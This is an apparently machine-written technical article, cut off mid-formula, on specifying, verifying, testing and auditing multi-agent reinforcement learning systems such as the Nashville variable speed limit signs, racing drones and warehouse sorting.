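# Verification, auditability and robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning systems

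## Systems of learning agents and why they are hard to assure

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, chooses actions and learns from a numerical reward. Engineers use the method when many decisions must be coordinated and a single central controller would be too large or too slow, as on a long stretch of motorway. Each agent's behaviour depends on what the others have learned, which makes it hard to show in advance that the whole system is safe.

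In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment at each step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximise the total reward over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to the end. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. The designer specifies the reward but not the behaviour, so someone has to find out after training what the agent has learned to do.

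### Modelling several agents at once

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple ⟨n, S, A₁ … Aₙ, R₁ … Rₙ, p, γ⟩, where:

- n is the number of agents;
- S is the set of states the environment can be in;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, and one action from each agent makes up a joint action **a**;
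- Rᵢ(s, **a**, s′) is the reward that agent i receives when **a** takes the environment from state s to state s′;
- p(s′ | s, **a**) is the probability of that transition;
- γ is the discount factor.

The agents' policies together form the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ). Agent i tries to maximise its expected discounted reward, Jᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(t)], which depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own. A high reward with one set of partners is therefore weak evidence that the agent will do well with another.

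The agents' rewards determine what kind of game they play. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish cooperative settings, where the agents' goals align, from adversarial ones, where one agent's gain hinders another's, and mixed ones, where their interests coincide at some moments and conflict at others. Mixed settings are the most awkward to assure. A team with one shared reward at least has a single number that falls when things go badly, but rival firms' pricing agents have no such number, so whoever judges them must bring a standard from outside the game.

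In practice, agents rarely see the whole state. Teams with one shared reward are then usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amato (2024) defines a Dec-POMDP as having the agents, states, actions and transitions of a Markov game, with a single reward function R for the team. The definition also includes a set of possible observations for each agent, a function O that gives the probability of each combination of observations, and either a discount factor or a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode. Since one observation may not reveal the state, an agent generally does better if its policy uses its history of observations and actions.

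The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of steps, and so does the number of policies. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then by Amato's formula each has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies over three steps, and the pair has 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which means that the worst cases take, roughly speaking, doubly exponential time. Checking a finished joint policy is easier than searching for the best one, but it still requires considering every combination of histories that the agents could have accumulated.

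Amato sorts the training methods by who has access to which information, and when:

- Centralised training and execution: one controller sees everything and chooses for everyone, during training and afterwards. Its action and observation spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents.
- Decentralised training and execution: each agent learns separately, with any single-agent method.
- Centralised training, decentralised execution: agents train with shared information, such as the true state or each other's policies, and act on their own observations once deployed. Amato describes this as the most common arrangement.

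Under the last arrangement, the information that made training run smoothly is unavailable at deployment, so a proof or test has to concern the policies as they run on local observations.

### Three systems from 2025 and 2026

The clearest case of such a system in public use controls speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*, describe 67 electronic speed-limit signs along 17 miles of road, each an agent in a Markov game. Every 30 seconds, each sign chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It observes traffic speed and occupancy (how densely vehicles fill the road) at its own sensor and the next one upstream, as well as the limit the next sign downstream just chose. All signs share one policy. The developers trained it in simulation with eight signs, tested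 it on a simulated corridor of 34, ran it on live data without letting it set the signs, and gave it control on March 8, 2024. In six months it made about 35 million decisions.

A mask removes any action that would make the limit drop by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next, and further hand-written rules correct the network's output where it strays too far from actual traffic speeds or exceeds the legal maximum. Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy directly controls the signs up to 98% of the time, but that figure excludes signs whose legal maximum is below 70 mph, a case the shared policy did not allow for. With every sign included, the share is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the difference comes from the legal-maximum rule, which overrides the policy at the lower-limit signs whenever traffic is light. At the other signs, the rules correct the policy more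 often in the rush hour, when its share falls to 93% westbound and 86.5% eastbound.

The developers' preliminary figure was a 26% fall in the crash rate with the variable speed limit signs active. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a 14% fall, from 18.4 to 15.8 crashes a month, and says secondary crashes halved. The evaluation compares crashes before and after deployment, but its deployment period starts in June 2023, more than eight months before the learned policy took over. It is therefore decent evidence that the corridor's traffic management as a whole made the road safer, but weaker evidence that the learned policy did.

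Drones trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning are still experimental. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced 220-gram quadrotors on a 75-metre indoor course at up to 22 metres a second. Up to four drones flew at once, and in some races a Swiss national champion piloted one of them. They trained the policy against a "league" of earlier versions of itself and policies from other training methods. In races between four autonomous drones, the drones completed an average of 91% of the course, with crashes ending some runs early. The real-world sample is small, with twelve flights in that configuration, and the stronger evidence comes from 64,000 simulated races.

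In the warehouse case, *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) treats each delivery destination in an Amazon sorting centre, rather than each robot, as an agent. Each agent requests chutes for its packages, up to ten new ones at a time, and an optimisation step then fits the requests to the chutes available. If a destination has too few chutes, its packages recirculate. In simulation, the ordinary learned policy performed well while packages arrived in the pattern it had trained on, but its performance fell markedly when the pattern shifted.

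### Four questions about such a system

"Is it safe?" is too broad to answer. Four narrower questions replace it, and each has its own methods.

| Term | Question |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does a model of the system meet a precisely written requirement in every case the model covers? |
| Robustness | Do performance and safety hold up under disturbed inputs, faulty teammates or hostile opponents? |
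| Auditability | Can an outsider establish, from records and behaviour, what the system did and why? |
| Accountability | Which identified parties must explain an outcome and answer for it? |

Verification is needed in addition to testing because tests only sample behaviour and can miss rare failures. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a further difficulty specific to learned control. A policy influences which states it reaches next, so small errors can add up over a long run even when each decision looks acceptable.

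*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after execution. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates this property, auditability, from accountability, which it treats as the goal that auditability makes possible. The paper is about language-model agents that call software tools, but the distinction also applies to agents trained together. So does one of its examples, in which a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) splits auditability into six properties to test separately.

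A system can be verifiable, auditable or robust without being all three. For example, two consecutive speed signs might be required never to let the limit drop by more than 10 mph from one to the next. A mask removes every action that would break this rule, so a short proof can show that the signs comply whatever the neural network outputs. But if the radar sensor by the signs freezes and keeps reporting free-flowing traffic while a queue builds up, both signs show 70 mph and drivers reach stationary cars without a warning. The system still meets its specification, because the limit does not drop between the signs, but it is not robust to the faulty input.

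Suppose further that the log records only the displayed speeds. An auditor then cannot tell whether the sensor, the network or a later correction produced the 70s, so the system also fails on auditability. A complete log would resolve this, but not whether the road agency, the software's developers or the firm that maintains the sensors is responsible for the crash. The example is invented, but unreliable sensors and data feeds are a real weakness. Drawing on the Nashville project, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) recommends getting them to work reliably before model development begins.

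### What several learners add to the problem

Some of these problems would arise with one agent, but having many agents adds others, starting with size. If each of n agents has k actions, there are kⁿ joint actions. Five of the Nashville signs, with five speeds each, have 5⁵ = 3,125 joint settings; the 34 westbound signs have about 6 × 10²³. The rule limiting speed drops between signs cuts the 3,125 settings to 728, but the count still more than triples with each added sign. These figures are for a single time step and leave out histories and traffic conditions. Nobody can check that many cases one by one, so every method of proof has to group cases together or split the system into parts.

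The next trouble is that each agent's environment shifts as the others learn, which researchers call non-stationarity. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and π₋ᵢ for their policies. From where agent i stands, the probability that its action leads to state s′ is

pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · p(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

summed over everything the others might do. The physics of the environment, p, can stay fixed for ever. As soon as the others update π₋ᵢ, the left-hand side changes, and what agent i had learned about the consequences of its actions is out of date.

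A game with two agents and two actions is enough to see it. Two robots meet at a doorway too narrow for both. Each can go or wait. Waiting earns 0, going through an empty doorway earns 1, and a collision costs each robot 4. In each cell robot A's reward comes first:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −4, −4 | 1, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let q be the probability that B goes. If A goes, its average reward is (1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q. Waiting gives 0, so A should go if q is below one fifth and wait if it is above. Early in training, B goes one time in ten, so A's best action is to go, for an average reward of 0.5. B then updates its policy and goes every time. The same action in the same doorway now gives A a reward of −4, so its best action is to wait.

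The problem gets worse if both robots learn at once. Suppose both start by waiting at the doorway, and each then switches to whatever would have been best against the other's last policy. Both go and collide, so both switch to waiting, then find the doorway empty and go again. Practical algorithms take smaller steps and often settle on a convention in which one robot yields, but which one yields can depend on chance events in training. A test of robot A from last week is evidence about how A behaves with last week's B, and B's further learning can invalidate that evidence even if A doesn't change.

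The third problem is that interaction between agents can cause harm even when every agent does well by its own measure. In the doorway, going was the right choice for each robot, given what it had seen of the other. The drone races show the same problem. Geles and colleagues trained some policies alone to fly the fastest lap, and these had the best average lap time of all, 4.93 seconds. When four copies of one such policy race in simulation, the probability of a collision at the first gate is 85% because all four choose the same racing line, a fault that inspecting each drone's lap times would not reveal.

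Emergent behaviour is a pattern that arises from the interaction of agents and that nobody specified for any of them. It can be welcome. Drones that learned together in one training run settled on complementary racing lines and almost never touched. But they had adapted to particular partners. When Geles and colleagues raced each of those policies against copies of itself, race completion dropped to about 60%. Policies from the league had a completion rate of about 90% with four drones, but only 56% with eight, twice the number they had trained with. A good safety record with familiar partners is therefore weak evidence of safety with unfamiliar partners or with a larger number of them.

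This matters for verification because the obvious way to deal with the size of the joint space is to check the agents one at a time. Marzari and colleagues formulate the problem this way for cooperative teams, counting a violation whenever at least one agent's policy breaks the required property. They leave open when such checks are enough to establish that the team is safe. The doorway example shows that they are not always enough, because "go" is acceptable for A and B individually but unsafe when both choose it. Checks on single agents can provide a guarantee for the team only if each agent's requirement includes something about what the others will do.

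A developer first states what the agents must and must not do in a form that a program can check, often in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about events over time. The developer then tries to prove that the trained team meets these requirements. Where this cannot be proved, a separate component can block unsafe actions during operation. The developer next tests for failures of coordination, then for failures under attack, and uses robustness training to try to reduce both. If the agents keep learning, all of these results must be established again. Records, audits of behaviour and the assignment of responsibility come after the system has acted, but what an auditor can establish depends on what the developer chose to log at the start.

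## Stating what the agents must and must not do

Before a program can check that "the drones should not collide", someone must decide what counts as a collision, over what period it must not happen and how much risk is acceptable. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, make these decisions for teams of five to seven simulated drones that search for targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Two drones collide when they occupy the same cell, a run lasts at most 200 steps, and the probability of a collision must not exceed 1%. Such decisions always leave something out. Here, two drones that swap neighbouring cells in a single step do not count as colliding, though real drones could collide making the same move.

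### Requirements about events over time

"Two drones occupy the same cell" is an atomic proposition, a statement that is either true or false in each state of the model. Temporal logic combines such statements into requirements about whole runs. A widely used version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed as a specification language in 1977. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "implies", it has operators for time:

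- next p: p is true at the next step;
- always p: p is true at every step;
- eventually p: p is true at some step, now or later;
- p until q: q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) translates three requirements for a self-driving car into formulas that use the operators "always" and "eventually". "No collision" becomes "always (the car's footprint does not overlap an obstacle)". "Obey speed limits" becomes "always (if the car is in a reduced-speed zone, its speed is at most the limit)". "Complete the route" becomes "eventually (the car is at the checkpoint)". The operators can also be nested. For example, "always (if a parking signal arrives, then eventually the robot is in the parking area)" requires the robot to respond to every signal.

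If two drones collide at step 7, they have violated "always no collision", and nothing they do later can change that. The first seven steps are a bad prefix, a finite beginning of a run that no continuation can make acceptable. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write their requirements in the safety fragment of linear temporal logic (LTL), where every violation has a bad prefix. A simple monitor can therefore detect any violation while the agents are running. "Eventually the drone reaches its goal" is not in the fragment, because a drone that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive. Adding a deadline, as in "the drone reaches its goal within 200 steps", puts the requirement in the fragment, because a drone that has not arrived by step 200 has violated it.

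A system satisfies an LTL formula only if every run it could produce does so. That is often too strict where sensors are noisy or policies choose at random. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) instead sets a bound on how likely an event may be. The drone requirement becomes

P≤0.01[eventually collision],

which reads: "the probability that a collision ever happens is at most one in a hundred." *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) pairs this formula with P≥0.99[no collision until goal], or "with probability at least 99%, the agent reaches its goal and does not collide on the way." The two look similar, but a drone that never takes off satisfies the first and fails the second.

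### Four kinds of requirement

Farooq and Iqbal check 18 properties, which they sort into safety, liveness and cooperation. A team that must deal with outsiders also needs strategic requirements, which concern what a group of agents can bring about.

| Kind | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Something bad never happens, or only rarely | P≤0.01[eventually collision] |
| Liveness | Something good happens | With probability at least 90%, the team captures every target within 200 steps |
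| Cooperation | A message changes what a teammate does | After one drone reports a target, a teammate heads for a different one |
| Strategic | A group can guarantee an outcome whatever the others do | Robot A can avoid a collision however robot B behaves |

Cooperation is hard to specify accurately. Farooq and Iqbal's formula for team awareness is true if, within ten steps of one drone discovering a target, another drone is sending the message code for "found". The formula can hold even if the second drone sends the code because it found the target itself, or if a teammate receives the message and ignores it. To require that the message makes a difference, the specification has to compare how often the teammate changes course when the message arrives with how often it does so when the message is suppressed. A formula about a single run cannot express this comparison, so the checker has to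 compute both probabilities and take the difference.

Strategic requirements need a separate logic, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). Its models are concurrent game structures. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) defines such a structure by its states, the moves each agent has in each state, and the state that follows from each combination of moves. A strategy is a rule that chooses an agent's next move based on the sequence of states so far. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ is true if the agents in group C have strategies that make φ true whatever the other agents do.

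In the doorway example from the previous section, two robots can each go or wait, and they collide if both go. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ "no collision" is true because A can wait. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ "A gets through" is false because B may go at the same moment. The formula ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ "one robot gets through and there is no collision" is true because the robots can agree on who waits.

An ATL formula of this kind describes what A could do, which may differ from what A learned to do in training. The strategies in the definition also depend on the full state, while a deployed robot has only its own observations. A true ATL formula therefore shows only that a safe policy exists in the model. Checking whether the trained policy is safe is a separate task, and the result depends on how the other agents behave.

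### What to assume about the other agents

Suppose training at the doorway has ended in a convention in which A always goes and B always waits. Does A satisfy P≤0.01[eventually collision] when the two meet?

It does if the check takes both trained policies as fixed. Every decision in the model then has a known probability, so the model becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random with no choices left to make. The checker returns a single number, here zero. Farooq and Iqbal's drone checks make this assumption. Fixing the policies gives the most precise answer and permits every useful behavior the team has learned, but the answer covers only those policies. If the operator retrains B, or a robot from another manufacturer comes to the doorway, the result no longer applies.

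At the other extreme, the check can allow B to do anything. With A's policy fixed, a model checker searches for the behaviour of B that gives the lowest probability of meeting the requirement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this probability. Here B can go, which makes a collision certain. A's policy therefore meets the requirement with fixed partners but not in the worst case.

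A worst-case proof is valuable because it still holds when B is faulty, hacked or not yet built, but requiring one reduces performance. The only policy for A that passes is to wait for ever, and if B must pass the same check, neither robot gets through. Adalat and colleagues describe the same loss in a game where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and must never both choose 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe against any teammate, both must choose 0, even when the team would earn more if one of them chose 1. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, argues that worst-case reasoning suits a hospital lift, which must reach every requested floor even if a child keeps pressing one button. It does not suit a self-driving car, because the best strategy would be to leave the car in the garage if every other driver might be conspiring to kill the passenger.

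A compromise between these extremes is to specify a constraint on B's behaviour and check A against every policy for B that satisfies it. If the constraint is that B never enters while A is at the doorway, A passes, and it still passes after B is retrained as long as B still satisfies the constraint. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) use this principle in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* to train controllers, including traffic lights in a network of nine intersections. Each controller learns against the worst behaviour that the constraints on its neighbours allow, and the separate results combine into a lower bound on the probability that the whole network meets its requirement.

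Someone still has to show that B keeps its promise, and promises that depend on one another can all be kept while the requirement fails. If each of the nine intersections promises to prevent congestion only while its neighbours do so, and all nine start out congested, no promise is broken but the traffic is still jammed. For safety requirements, the remedy is to prove by induction that no intersection becomes congested: every intersection starts uncongested, and if all of them are uncongested at one step, each remains so at the next. The section on blocking unsafe actions discusses such sets of promises, called contracts, further.

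The other way is to assume that B pursues its own interests. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Rational verification means checking whether a temporal-logic formula holds in some equilibrium, or in all of them. The doorway example has three equilibria. In two, one robot always goes and the other always waits, so they never collide. In the third, each robot goes with probability one fifth, which makes both indifferent between going and waiting, and they collide 4% of the time. P≤0.01[eventually collision] therefore holds in some equilibria but not all. Brice studies a version of rational verification that fixes one agent's strategy and considers only rational responses to it. If A always goes, B's best response is to wait, and A passes.

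This assumption suits agents with different owners, such as rival firms' pricing programs, but checking it takes a lot of computation. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues report in *On computational tractability for rational verification* that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL specifications, so the worst cases take doubly exponential time, whereas ordinary LTL model checking needs only polynomial memory. Tools exist for small models, such as the EVE system described in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020). EVE takes a model and each agent's goal as an LTL formula and checks whether a further formula holds in some or every equilibrium. Brice also points out that some games have no equilibrium of the required kind, so a requirement on "every rational response" holds automatically in them, even for a strategy that always does badly. Brice proposes testing against the responses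 that come closest to being rational.

A further weakness is that trained agents may not be at an equilibrium. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli trained agents on eight small games, each agent with its own temporal goal. In a harvesting game, one agent had to collect an apple and avoid being "zapped" by another player, with probability at least 80%. Its estimated success probability was 81.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the result did not prove that the agent met the requirement. When the researchers retrained the agents one at a time against frozen opponents, the agents' success probabilities rose by a combined 0.206. The researchers treat anything above 0.05 as a sign that the agents need more training. An argument that assumed equilibrium play would therefore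 not have applied to these agents.

For most real systems, it makes sense to use different assumptions for different agents. An operator can make its own robots keep to specified behaviour because it controls their software. For people and other firms' machines, it should assume the worst behaviour that physical limits such as top speed and minimum stopping distance allow, since it cannot enforce tighter limits.

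### How specifications go wrong

A proof is useful only if the requirement it proves is sound, and the numbers in requirements are often poorly justified. Farooq and Iqbal attribute their 1% limit on the probability of a collision per run to AC 90-48, an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By their account, it specifies a probability below 1% of "loss of separation" for drones. The stated purpose of the 2022 edition, *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance*, is to help pilots see and avoid other aircraft, and it states that it is neither mandatory nor a regulation. Loss of separation also means that aircraft came too close, which is much less serious than a collision. At 1% per run, an operator that flies 100 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one collision. An operator can set a defensible limit by starting from the number of accidents it can accept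 in a year and calculating the probability this allows per run.

The probability also depends on where runs begin. Farooq and Iqbal draw the drones' starting positions uniformly from the whole grid, so their figures are averages over mostly well-spread starts. Suppose 2% of such starts place two drones side by side, one in ten of those runs ends in a collision, and no other run does. The average collision rate is 0.2%, and the team passes. If the operator launches all the drones from one pad, every start is a close one and the rate is 10%. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) addresses this problem in a test plan for a single vehicle by supplementing 500 random trials with 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle. A stricter specification would require the bound to hold from every permitted starting state, rather than on average.

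Developers sometimes skip the specification and rely on a penalty in the reward. With the doorway's rewards, A earns more on average by going whenever B goes less than one time in five, so a robot that has learned to maximise its reward perfectly will accept a collision risk of almost 20%. Raising the collision penalty from 4 to 99 lowers that threshold to 1%, but only if the reward for getting through stays at exactly 1 and A has estimated B's behaviour correctly.

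Because of discounting, even a reward given only for meeting the specification can favour a policy that meets it less often. Adalat and colleagues show that if an episode ends on success after T steps, a reward of 1 for that success is worth γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time in 20 steps scores 0.95 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.78, while one that succeeds 99% of the time in 60 steps scores only 0.54. Training therefore favours the faster policy, which fails five times as often. Setting γ to 1 removes this bias in tasks that always end. For episodes of up to 200 steps, keeping the bias below one percentage point requires γ to be at least 0.99995.

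The hardest failure to guard against is a harm that nobody listed in the specification. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a route planner, a safety system that braked hard near obstacles and a controller that limited steering at low speed. Each worked as intended. On a sharp turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit took the car off its planned path, the safety system braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, which could leave the car stuttering in the middle of an intersection. This behavior would have satisfied a specification that listed only collisions. Before trying to prove anything, it helps to check whether a policy could satisfy every formula by standing still. If it could, the specification needs a liveness requirement, and possibly a rule about where standing still is dangerous.

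Adding rules can create conflicts. Singapore's driving handbooks advise leaving a metre when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a solid double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that an autonomous vehicle may have to break one of these rules when a badly parked car blocks a narrow lane. Writing both rules as formulas exposes the conflict before deployment, but someone still has to decide which rule takes priority.

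## Proving properties of a trained team

The narrowest proof about a learned policy covers one decision by one network. It leaves out the other agents and everything that happens after the decision, but proofs about whole teams use many of the same techniques.

### One network, one decision

Suppose a robot's network scores three actions, "forward", "left" and "right", from laser scanner readings, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. To check that the robot won't drive into an obstacle directly ahead, Marzari and colleagues specify the network f and two sets. The input region X contains the scanner readings for this situation, allowing for sensor error. The unsafe region Y contains every output in which "forward" scores at least as high as the other two actions. The robot is safe in this situation if no input in X gives an output in Y.

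One way to check this is to search for a violating input. A solver takes the network and the condition "the output is in Y" as a set of constraints, and looks for an input in X that satisfies them all. If it finds one, the developer has a failure to reproduce. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the requirement for all of X.

The other way is to bound all the outputs at once. The verifier starts with the range of each input, works out the range of each neuron in turn, and ends with a region R(X) that contains every output the network can produce from X. R(X) usually contains some impossible outputs as well, so it is an over-approximation. There are three cases:

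- R(X) and Y do not overlap. No input in X leads to an unsafe action, so this proves safety.
- R(X) lies entirely inside Y. Every input in X leads to an unsafe action.
- R(X) lies partly inside Y. The check is inconclusive, and the verifier usually splits X into smaller regions and tries each one.

Under Marzari and colleagues' formal definition, this method reports a violation only in the second case. A policy that fails on half of X does not meet that condition, so a result of "no violation" does not prove that the policy is safe.

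*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example of a bound that is too loose. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), which lies between 0 and 1. Another computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), which lies between 0 and 2. The output z is the first minus the second, or 0 if that is negative. Because x₁ + x₂ is never smaller than x₂ − x₁, z is always 0. Subtracting the smallest value of the second neuron from the largest value of the first gives an upper bound of 1, which is too high because the two neurons never have those values at the same time.

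An exact answer requires going through cases, because each ReLU neuron either passes on a weighted sum of its inputs ("on") or outputs 0 ("off"). For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But a small policy with two layers of 64 neurons has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, combinations of on and off. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking them one by one, but the problem is NP-hard. ReLU networks can encode logical formulas, so a method that was fast on every network would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

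In Marzari and colleagues' comparison on control tasks, tools that combine bounds with splitting handled large numbers of queries better than exact solvers did. Finding all the failing inputs, which helps a developer decide where to retrain, is even harder. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

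Proving that a network responds correctly at each step does not guarantee that the system stays safe over many steps. Suppose a network provably brakes whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and decelerating at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so braking at 10 metres is too late to avoid a collision. Proving each agent safe on its own also does not guarantee that the agents are safe together. Two drones that provably never enter an occupied cell can still collide by entering the same empty cell at the same time.

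### Covering several steps

To cover a whole run, a verifier has to link each decision to the next through a model of the environment. Earlier work by Lomuscio and others could do this for several agents without memory, or for one agent with it. Hosseini and colleagues extend it to several agents with memory, each of which carries a hidden state (a list of numbers that summarises its past observations) from one step to the next. The environment in these models may move to any state in a permitted set, so a proof holds for every change the model permits, such as different winds, but gives no probabilities.

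For requirements with a deadline, an algorithm can always find the answer, given enough time. But errors in the bounds build up with each step. In the full version of the small example, the network adds its previous output to the next one. The upper bound on z is then 2 after two steps and 3 after three, although z is always 0. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use bounds only to settle as many neurons as possible, and leave the rest to an exact solver. In the example, x₁ + x₂ can never be negative, so the second neuron passes on its sum and needs no splitting into cases. For a ten-step check of a simulated lunar lander, this method cut the time from 23–37 minutes to 7–9 minutes.

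Without a deadline the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case, but some cases have short proofs. To prove that something always holds, it is enough to find an invariant, which is a set of acceptable states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave. Hosseini and colleagues used an invariant to prove that one recurrent network keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. To disprove that something eventually happens, it is enough to find a run in which it does not happen and the system returns to an earlier state, because the system could repeat that loop forever.

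The multi-agent test had two or four agents that had to spread out over landmarks. The networks had only two recurrent layers of eight neurons, and the time bound in the requirement went up to nine steps. Run time grew almost exponentially with that bound, so the method is far from proving anything about a 200-step drone flight.

Memory also complicates checks of a single decision, because an agent's action depends on what it remembers. Under Marzari and colleagues' definition, a team violates its requirement if at least one agent i has a feasible hidden state hᵢ for which fᵢ(hᵢ, oᵢ) is in Y. Here oᵢ is the agent's current observation, and a hidden state is feasible if some real history could have produced it. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) shows that ignoring feasibility can greatly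 inflate the estimated violation rate. In a small navigation task, an exact method found violations in 1.4% of feasible hidden states. Testing the policy on random hidden states gave 23.9%, because most of them were not feasible. When the researchers trained a classifier to recognise feasible hidden states and discarded the rest, the estimate fell to 1.4%.

They then applied the method to pairs of robots that must both push when they stand in front of a box. The violation rate was 1.18% on a 10-by-10 grid and 1.73% on a 20-by-20 grid. The stated error margins are 1.76 and 2.12 percentage points, so both true rates could be close to zero, and the rate on the larger grid could be almost 4%. Marzari and Marchesini report only the worse robot's rate. If each robot fails 1.73% of the time, the chance that at least one of them fails can be as high as 3.46%.

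### Model checking the joint policy

If the environment has finitely many states and every policy is fixed, the system is a Markov chain, so a developer can use a model checker to calculate the probability of a collision exactly, up to rounding, instead of estimating it. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built *COOL-MC*, a tool that does this for single agents with the model checker Storm. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023) extended it to teams in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*.

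The tool starts from the initial state, gives each network its observation and combines the networks' actions into a joint action. It adds only the states to which this joint action can lead, with their probabilities, and then does the same for each new state until no more appear. The probability x(s) of ever reaching a bad state from state s then follows from a set of linear equations: x(s) is 1 if s is bad, 0 if no bad state is reachable from s, and otherwise

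x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · x(s′),

summed over all possible next states s′.

In one example, three trains have to reach their stations, and each move has a 5% chance of failing because of a malfunction. The full model has 217 states, but the trained team can reach only 10 of them before the check for delays is complete. The probability of a delay is 9.75%, which equals 1 − 0.95², the chance of at least one malfunction in two moves.

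The reduction is larger in a factory example with four machines and two jobs. The full model has 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory after 22 minutes. The chain for the trained team has about 11,600 states, though building it and checking one property took up to 2 hours and 20 minutes. The team finishes all the jobs with a probability of only 58%, and in 22% of runs two machines take the same job at once.

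The method still has to build the joint model, so it cannot handle many agents. Gross and colleagues tested this with the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which neighbours at a round table share forks. A check of the full model ran out of memory at 11 agents. Their method worked with 18 but failed at 19, because the number of joint actions it had to go through for each state doubled with every added agent.

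*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies the method to turn-based games. Verification did not finish within 24 hours for a full Pokémon battle, but it took under seven minutes for a simplified endgame, with 6,720 states instead of 31.5 million.

Both versions treat each policy as if it always takes its most probable action. This can give a wrong answer for a policy that chooses at random. In the doorway equilibrium where each robot goes one time in five, the tool would model both robots as always waiting and report a collision probability of zero instead of 4%.

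### Agents outside the developer's control

If another company's robot may behave in any way at all, the developer needs to model the system as a game rather than a Markov chain. PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, calculates what a group of agents can guarantee whatever the others do. It works on an explicit model of the game and does not take trained networks as input.

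Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, bring networks into such games but limit their role to perception. In their parking example, two vehicles move around a square and compete for two parking spaces. A network converts each vehicle's exact coordinates into one of 16 grid cells, and everything else in the model is ordinary symbolic rules. Since all the positions in a cell look the same to the agents, the algorithm can group infinitely many positions into finitely many regions and calculate one value for each. It does so by repeating the update

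V(s) = max min [r + γ · E V(s′)],

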